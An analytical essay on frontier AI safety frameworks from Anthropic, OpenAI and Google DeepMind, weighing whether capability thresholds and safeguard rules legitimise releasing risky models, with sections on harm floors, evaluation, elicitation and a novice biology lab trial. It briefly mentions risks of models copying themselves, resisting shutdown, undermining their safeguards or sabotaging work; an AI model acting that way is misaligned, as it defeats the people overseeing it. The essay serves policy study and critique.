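# Do published frontier safety thresholds legitimise the deployment of risky AI systems?

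## What a frontier safety framework allows, and what legitimising a release means

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most developers worry about the same few causes: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research or escape human control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and lawmakers have since begun to require them. Critics argue that a framework makes the release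 of a dangerous model look acceptable. Defenders answer that companies could release such models anyway, so a framework can only restrain them.

### The if-then rule

Nearly every framework centres on a rule of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky set out this form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), calling such rules "if-then commitments" and presenting them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology more than necessary.

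The X is a capability threshold, a described level of ability. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. The Y in this case has two parts. OpenAI requires security controls that protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and it requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. Those safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, or restricting access to vetted customers.

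According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers commonly evaluate a model's capabilities before adding safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, they either analyse the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, or write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

The idea came from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. The main example is a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not get that help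 and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building further models of that kind. But a developer that did both, METR wrote, "could continue deploying systems with these capabilities".

That clause was part of the appeal. METR was trying to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. It proposed to both groups that developers should stop if tests found dangers that protections could not contain, and otherwise continue.

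Anthropic had published the first policy of this type a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. The company stressed the restrictive side in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it said the most notable part was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Governments took up the idea in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised there to publish their own frameworks. The text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They are to deploy a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds" and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all.

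METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The policies differ a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, and conditions for halting a deployment in a slightly different nine.

### "Until" and "may"

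OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models at the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". This makes adequate safeguards a necessary condition for release, but the company could judge its safeguards excellent and still withhold the model without breaking its word.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which a 2026 policy has since replaced, instead sets a sufficient condition for release under the company's own rules. Anthropic "may deploy or store a model if" it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model is far enough below the thresholds that ordinary protections are adequate. The second is that the model has passed a threshold, but Anthropic has put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model is not close to the next threshold. In the summary, Anthropic goes further and says it "will proceed to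 deployment" once it has met the safeguard standard and made that check.

On its face, then, only Anthropic's wording grants permission, but the companies differ less than their sentences suggest. Anthropic opens the same document with a restriction, pledging not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has brought the risk below acceptable levels. Together, the two statements amount to "if and only if". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer also decide "any deployment-related issues", so they could presumably decline to release a model that had passed.

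OpenAI's "until", meanwhile, comes to work a lot like "may" once it goes through the company's procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the safeguards, including an assessment of residual risk. OpenAI then lists three things the group can do:

- find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment;
- ask for further evaluation of the safeguards;
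- find them insufficient, and recommend other deployment conditions or better safeguards that would be sufficient.

A finding that the safeguards are sufficient comes with a recommendation to deploy, and none of the three options pairs that finding with advice against release. The case then goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, who is responsible for "accepting any residual risks" and for the final decision. Leadership may still say no, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, which the board can reverse. But meeting the conditions for deployment ordinarily leads to deployment. The restriction is stronger at the higher threshold, "Critical", where OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

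Whichever form a company uses, the condition depends on the company's own judgement, so a mistaken assessment can still satisfy it. The Seoul signatories deploy if *they assess* that the risk is low enough. OpenAI's group must be *confident*, and Anthropic must *determine* that it has met its standard.

Other developers have been more openly permissive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". Under one of these, a model passes if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The paper also quotes xAI as saying that the expected benefits of some releases "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so xAI could still deploy a model that fails.

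In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the framework's wording alone, classifying each provision by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They concluded that OpenAI demands no evaluation of any risk, encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

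The finding about the chief executive is a solid reading of the text, since OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, though the board may reverse the decision. The word "encourages" is less well supported. It rests on OpenAI having dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its operations. A company that stops labelling a tier makes it public that it will not hold those models back, but it would not have had to hold them back without a framework either. Coggins and colleagues studied what the text permits, not how the company has behaved.

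### Three senses of "legitimise"

Legitimising a release means giving it a standing it would otherwise lack. The word covers three kinds of standing, which people in this debate tend to conflate.

One way a framework can legitimise a release is by giving it legal cover, meaning that following the framework protects the developer from a penalty or lawsuit it would otherwise face. A purely voluntary framework gives little obvious protection, but that may change once a statute refers to it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

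Internal approval depends on who wins arguments inside the company, and a framework changes what those arguments are about. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to ship and a product manager disagrees. Under a framework, they argue about whether the safeguards report meets the standard rather than about the danger itself, and the dispute is settled when the advisory group says it does. The framework can also help the engineer, who gains a documented ground for refusal when the report falls short. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its policy or about how the company implements it, but a concern that the standard itself is too low would be hard to fit under either heading.

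The remaining sense is public acceptance, in which customers, officials and journalists come to regard the release as responsible. Developers seek this. OpenAI describes accountability as necessary so that the public, governments and its peers "can trust in our adherence to this policy". Adherence is narrower than safety, and an outsider can easily mistake one for the other. Critics saw the problem within weeks of the first policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) complained that the approach allows "overselling while underdelivering". simeon_c also objected that the name "responsible scaling" assumes one can scale responsibly, and proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

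Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a more political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that a risk threshold expresses how much danger a society is willing to bear, and that AI companies and allied safety organisations have taken that decision over from democratic institutions. They write about military and national-security use, where developers can undercut established safety standards. Their point about who decides applies more easily to commercial releases than their point about undercutting standards.

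### The charge, the reply and a test

Put together from these criticisms, the charge runs roughly as follows.

1. A developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, and publishes the safeguards that would make a model with those abilities fit for release.
2. The same developer tests the model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.
3. Some risk of severe harm remains, and the developer accepts it on behalf of people who had no part in the decision.
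4. Once the developer has published its finding, staff, officials and the public treat the release as responsible.
5. Some of these releases would otherwise have met with refusal, delay or lasting blame.
6. The framework therefore legitimises the deployment of risky systems.

The companies' own documents largely support the description of what developers do. But the conclusion depends on empirical claims about how other people respond and what would have happened otherwise, and close reading of the documents cannot establish these.

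Defenders of these frameworks dispute that they permit release, because release was already lawful by default. An American company in 2023 needed no official's permission to put a new model on sale, so a framework could not give it that freedom. A company that adopts one can only give up options, by taking on tests it could have skipped and naming conditions under which it will wait. *RSPs are pauses done right* presents the policies as a restriction, saying that labs "can only scale" depending on what evaluations find. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the concept, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk, because they create urgency about protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures come too slowly. METR's point of comparison was "business as usual".

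This reply seems right against the claim that frameworks grant legal permission, at least where no law gives them force. It is weaker against the other two senses of legitimising. Staff, customers or a board can resist a lawful release, and a framework that reassures them removes an obstacle even though the law already allowed the release.

The reply also assumes that the alternative to a framework is nothing, when it might have been regulation. Coggins and colleagues note the suspicion that companies regulate themselves partly to keep outside regulators away. In October 2023, after readers objected, METR edited its page to say that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation. An accompanying note records readers' further worry that METR would seem to be calling conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, supposing the whole world could reliably achieve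 one. Christiano likewise denies that voluntary policies can replace regulation. These statements of intent do not establish how legislators used the policies.

So the dispute is about whether frameworks have led to anything being released or excused that otherwise would not have been. Evidence of the first would be a model that managers, staff or the board were inclined to hold back, but that was released because it had cleared the company's procedure. Evidence of the second would be a harm or near miss after which the developer escaped a penalty or serious criticism by showing that it had followed its policy. Every model that a company delayed or restricted because of its framework is evidence for the other side, and if the frameworks' defenders are right, these are the only cases to be found.

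The answer also depends on what the framework is compared with. A framework that delayed one dangerous model by a month has done some good compared with having no rules. But if legislators would otherwise have passed a binding limit, the same framework could have done harm without ever loosening a company's own standards. A critic who makes this argument would need evidence about what the legislators would have done.

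## Where the line is drawn and what lies below it

A developer applies the special rules in its framework only to models that cross one of its thresholds, and releases every other model under its ordinary precautions. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore decides which dangers can delay a release, before anyone tests a particular model.

### From a harm to a test

A developer could base a safety threshold on computing power, risk or capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares these options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. A limit on the probability and size of the harm comes closest to what people care about, but developers cannot yet estimate either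 reliably. Most have compromised on capabilities, which they can test, although the results leave out much about how people will use the model.

To make a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm, such as a deliberate epidemic, and works out how somebody might cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this threat modelling, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts interview experts, run tabletop exercises and study earlier technologies to find out who might attempt an attack and what they would need. They can also start from something models already do and ask what harm it might lead to. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

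The developer then names the capability that would get an attacker past the difficult stages. For biology, the big companies have all chosen much the same capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls it "non-expert uplift", meaning that the model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. Finally, the developer picks proxy tests for that capability, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol better than the resources people already have.

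A model could pass all of these tests without making an attack possible, since an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends treating the threshold mainly as a trigger for more assessment or safeguards. It also admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each developer has to judge how much help is too much.

Small differences in wording can also matter. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices creating a known threat, while Amazon's concerns non-experts who can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that helped a student grow a pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

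### OpenAI's five criteria and two levels

OpenAI publishes the criteria by which it decides whether a risk gets a threshold at all. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk is:

- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
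- severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the company's floor for severe harm;
- net new: people could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to get a threshold. Coggins and colleagues object that a capability does not need to be measurable, net new or instantaneous to enable severe harm. They are plainly right about measurability, since being hard to test does not make a danger smaller. OpenAI presumably includes that criterion because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it leaves some of the least understood risks without a threshold.

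Three categories met the criteria in 2025, and OpenAI gave each two levels. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to the right tools, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
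| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

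The consequences of reaching High differ by category. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires everything it requires in biology and, before it uses the model widely in-house, also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that no other category triggers this additional requirement.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls at the High level. A general rule elsewhere in the document requires every High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but OpenAI does not specify what those safeguards would be for self-improvement. It treats High as an early milestone, by which it should have made good progress on the protections it will need at Critical.

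When OpenAI published this version, it had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these thresholds. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework, so the rewrite is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but it does mean the company was reconsidering its rules when it already had a particular model to apply them to.

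### An attack that kills 200 people

Suppose a small group, with a model's help, releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 200 people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would not class this as severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the attack would count under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. That document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the *Preparedness Framework* threshold is about 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for financial losses.

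OpenAI's higher floor is less unusual than this comparison suggests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, and the station attack would not meet that definition either. OpenAI's financial floor, though, is well above both the British figure and the "tens of billions of dollars" that the Forum gives as typical of such frameworks. OpenAI says it set a high floor so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

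The floor matters mostly when OpenAI chooses its categories. Once chemistry is included, the company asks whether a model helps novices make a known chemical threat, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A model that could help with the station attack might therefore reach High even though the attack falls below the floor.

OpenAI applies the same floor when it judges safeguards, which have to minimise "the associated risk of severe harm". On a strict reading, safeguards could be sufficient if they prevented attacks that kill thousands but left smaller ones possible. This probably matters less in practice, because a filter that blocks advice on nerve agents cannot distinguish users planning small attacks from those planning large ones.

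Suppose the group uses a bomb instead. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework does not call for evaluating whether models can help develop high-yield explosives. The Frontier Governance Framework has no category for explosives either, although 200 deaths is four times its floor. A lower floor covers more events on paper, but it can affect a release only if the developer has named the relevant capability and tested for it.

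OpenAI also lowered its harm floor by a factor of 40 without changing how capable a model has to be to reach the existing thresholds. For biology and chemistry, the middle and top tiers in the legal document repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. This suggests that the capability descriptions are only loosely tied to any particular death toll.

### What happens below High

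When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. So by its own account, every model it had released by that point was below the threshold.

OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and compares the results with levels it has set in advance. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action". The group can also ask for a deeper investigation. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased a lot. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,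 criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI still trains its models to refuse harmful requests and enforces its usage policies. Coggins and colleagues list tests that OpenAI ran on two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for matters outside the tracked categories, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), hallucinations, bias and deception. But these tests have no level, published beforehand, at which a bad result would trigger specific safeguards.

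The models to worry about are those just below OpenAI's High threshold. Microsoft's framework gives some idea of what they might be able to do, because it has kept a "Medium" level. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a Medium model gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI has no level for this. Its High threshold covers novices and known threats, and its Critical threshold covers experts and new ones. The omission makes some sense, since an expert may well be able to make a known agent anyway, but a model that saved such an expert six months of work could still raise the risk of an attack.

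Google DeepMind (2025) takes a more gradual approach to its thresholds. It says it applies safety and security measures as part of standard development, before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a new kind of level in some domains, called Tracked Capability Levels.

### Does OpenAI encourage "Medium" releases?

Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory to conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the deployment of Medium models. The theory studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder for the people who use it. A football, for instance, makes it easier to play a game, but only for people who have found it and know how to play. They analysed how the framework's provisions affect three sets of users in this way: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee.

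Researchers compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 groups. OpenAI gave no priority to evaluating 21 of them. This count overstates the framework's gaps, because the groups include environmental harm, the rights of AI systems and unequal performance across social groups, and one would not expect most of these in a plan for preventing mass-casualty attacks. The framework also omits some risks within a group it does cover, such as explosives and autonomous weapons, and these gaps are more significant.

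Their finding that OpenAI does not "demand" evaluation of any risk depends partly on the nature of the document. They describe it as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which cannot force the chief executive to do anything. That is fair, but it would be equally true of the strictest voluntary policy, so the finding does not show whether OpenAI wrote a strict rule or a lax one. OpenAI does state that every covered model undergoes its automated tests before deployment.

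The text supports the claim about "Medium" less well. The 2025 rules no longer include that label, so OpenAI cannot rate a model Medium under them. Coggins and colleagues give the example of o1, which OpenAI released after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. But OpenAI released o1 under the previous version, which already allowed the release of models rated Medium. Goldman and Kahn describe the old rule as a promise not to release anything above "medium risk".

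They also cite the option to recommend no further action, which they read as discouraging the advisory group from asking for more safeguards. But the same list lets the group order a deeper investigation, so "allows" seems the better word, and "allows" is the neutral category in their own scheme. OpenAI puts no special obstacle in the way of models below High. This is a weaker finding than encouragement, though it may still worry anyone who thinks the High threshold is set too high.

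When OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, outsiders lost the company's own judgement that a model had moved from Low to Medium, which used to be a warning that High might be next. They can still look at the scores, since OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for major deployments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, concedes that the two levels arguably had no function, because everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. It still favours keeping them because they placed each model on a scale and so helped people think about how capabilities compared.

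### Risks that get no threshold

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models, on a scale from low to critical. It dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse.

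Several experts told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping somebody build a weapon. This argument has some merit. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and the same ability could presumably be used to spread them.

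The anonymous researcher's argument is better than OpenAI's own. A manipulation campaign might swing a national election without killing anyone or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It would stay below OpenAI's floor however well anyone measured it, so better tests alone could not bring persuasion back.

Persuasion returned in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI names influence operations and election interference among the risks, but calls its approach exploratory and sets out no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. The law led OpenAI to list the risk, but OpenAI has still not said what level of persuasive ability would make it hold a model back.

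*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) uses this history as its opening example of an "orphan risk", one that a company's safety arrangements are not organised to address. Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it. He writes that there was little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the year between OpenAI's two documents, but that regulators had begun to influence the list of risks.

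Maynard identifies four filters that a risk must pass to stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI openly uses measurability and severity as criteria. The role of competitive cost is harder to establish from published documents, since a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a risk because tracking it was expensive. The severity filter is enough to explain OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion.

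Other risks have no threshold, even though they could easily be severe enough to warrant one. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories" because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which limits how fully it can study them. The same list includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI says it needs better threat models or measurements before it can track these categories properly, but it does attach some consequences to them. For example, if a model has reached High in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite any ability to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered.

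Harms that build up slowly are also missing. Coggins and colleagues cite allegations that chatbots' persuasive abilities have already contributed to numerous deaths. If that is right, the deaths happened one at a time, in separate conversations. Such a pattern does not easily meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and the legal framework would not capture it either, because it counts deaths from a single incident.

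The Frontier Model Forum defends keeping the list short. It gives four features that mark out the risks that belong in these frameworks:

- the model adds to the danger, beyond what existing tools make possible;
- the harm could be severe and large in scale;
- there is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one;
- it could happen too fast to stop, or be impossible to reverse.

For most other harms, a company can release a model, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. An engineered epidemic may leave no chance to correct them, so the developer has to act before it has any experience to learn from. The Forum adds that sorting risks by severity lets companies focus on the most serious ones, and that governments broadly agree about these dangers, while views of other AI risks vary more between cultures.

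These are good reasons for giving extreme risks special treatment, but weaker reasons for publishing no limits on anything else, since a company could adopt lighter rules for lesser harms, as Microsoft does with its Medium level. The Forum itself says that developers should not decide alone which risks are acceptable, and that the decision requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures".

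A narrow scope can also give a company an answer to its critics. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. This is some evidence that a framework's boundary can help to excuse a release that falls outside it, but it is limited because OpenAI was free to release GPT-4.1 without a report anyway, and fewer people might have asked for one if the company had never promised reports on frontier models.

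## How a model is judged to be above or below the line

Thresholds such as "meaningful help to a novice" cannot be measured directly, so developers judge whether a model has reached one by combining test scores with expert opinion. If they wrongly decide that a model is below the line, they release it with only ordinary precautions and a record of having passed its tests.

### From a score to a verdict

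OpenAI's staff compile the scores from its automated tests, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group orders a deeper investigation (a "deep dive"), experts might try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators might run their own tests, or researchers might run a study in a real laboratory. The verdict then reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

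Some judgement is unavoidable because a test may contain errors, or the model may have seen the questions during training, and applying the score mechanically would then give the wrong answer. But OpenAI gives no formula for weighing a worrying score against an expert's reassuring opinion, so an outsider cannot work out the verdict from the scores. Google DeepMind also feeds the results of its early-warning tests into "holistic assessments". Anthropic is the most candid of the three, saying in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, that it cannot yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

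OpenAI also treats high and low scores differently. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. A set of low scores can therefore be enough to place a model below the threshold, but a model with a high score may still be judged below it after further discussion. This makes sense if the tests are easier than the real task. It also means that the company has the most room for judgement when a model scores high.

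Chemistry gets less direct scrutiny than biology. OpenAI prioritises biological tests, because biological attacks could be worse, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biology and chemistry category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might be judged below the threshold despite its chemistry ability.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that solves 40 out of 100 problems might solve 60 if someone phrased the questions better, let it try several times or connected it to a search engine. Researchers call getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation".

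OpenAI tries to test what a determined attacker could get from a model. It uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it might also retrain the model for the task, as an attacker could. Even so, it regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

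Developers do not always elicit this thoroughly. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities was low. It also admitted that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy, because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

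Calling a score a lower bound on a model's ability is in some tension with using a low score to rule out a danger. A low score can do so only if the test covers something an attacker would need and the testers have elicited the model's best performance. A model that cannot explain why a cell culture died, even with every assistance, probably cannot coach a beginner through making a virus. But if the testers elicited its performance badly, the low score reflects their methods and is very little evidence of what the model can do.

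### "Cannot rule out"

A developer may have no proof that a model near a threshold is above or below it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as over the line without direct evidence, because it was "unable to rule out" that they were. It said this about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026, before further tests convinced it that the model had reached the Critical level.

This practice supports the defenders' case because a developer that follows it strengthens safeguards when it suspects danger, whereas a company looking for an excuse to release could have demanded proof first. But OpenAI says only that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which does not commit it to doing so every time.

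How much a developer loses by being cautious also depends on the threshold. OpenAI can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so once it has built them for one High model, it loses little by classifying the next one as High too. A Critical verdict can halt development, so a developer has much more reason to dispute it.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did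 some of the work that passing the threshold would have required. This is better than doing nothing, but it lets the company decide how much of the work to do.

The doubt extends to biology, where AINews reported that Anthropic had acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring its thresholds. If "cannot rule out" becomes the usual verdict, outsiders will learn less from the label, because it will cover both models that clearly have the ability and models that the company could not show to lack it.

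### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20% of new models are really over a threshold, and that the tests catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Nobody knows the true rates, so these numbers are invented to show how the errors add up.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are over the line. The tests catch 160 of them and miss 40. Of the 800 models below the line, the tests flag 80 and clear 720. The developer therefore clears 760 models, and 40 of these, or about 5%, are over the line.

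An error rate that may seem tolerable for one model adds up over many. If a developer clears 20 models, each with a 5.3% chance of a wrong verdict, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 66% (1 − 0.947^20).

| Models really over the line | Share of these caught | Harmless models flagged | Cleared models that are over | Chance of a miss in 20 clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
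| 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 95% | 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 18% | 98% |

The middle row shows what a "cannot rule out" policy might do. The developer misses fewer dangerous models, but it puts safeguards on 320 of the 800 harmless ones, up from 80. In the last row, the tests are as good as in the first, but the models are more capable and half of them are now over the line, so a clean result is much less reassuring. A developer whose models are getting more capable needs better tests just to keep the same error rate.

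The errors would not really be independent, because a developer tends to reuse its tests, and a flaw that hides one model's ability may hide its successor's too. This makes a long run without misses more likely than the table shows, but it also makes misses come in clusters. A miss does not in itself mean a disaster, since somebody still has to successfully misuse the model.

The first row also helps assess whether thresholds legitimise risky deployment. Releasing all 1,000 models without testing would put out 200 dangerous ones without special safeguards, and testing reduces that number to 40. For the tests to do more harm than good here, their reassurance would have to lead developers to release more than five times as many models as they otherwise would. That seems unlikely for companies that were already releasing models as fast as they could. More plausibly, people treat a 5% chance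 of error as zero and drop other precautions they would have kept. The calculation also leaves out the 160 dangerous models that the tests catch, which developers may still release after adding safeguards.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

In most biology tests, a model answers questions on a screen, whereas the thresholds are about what people can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure this directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

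For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with chatbots managed this (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the chatbots helped. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

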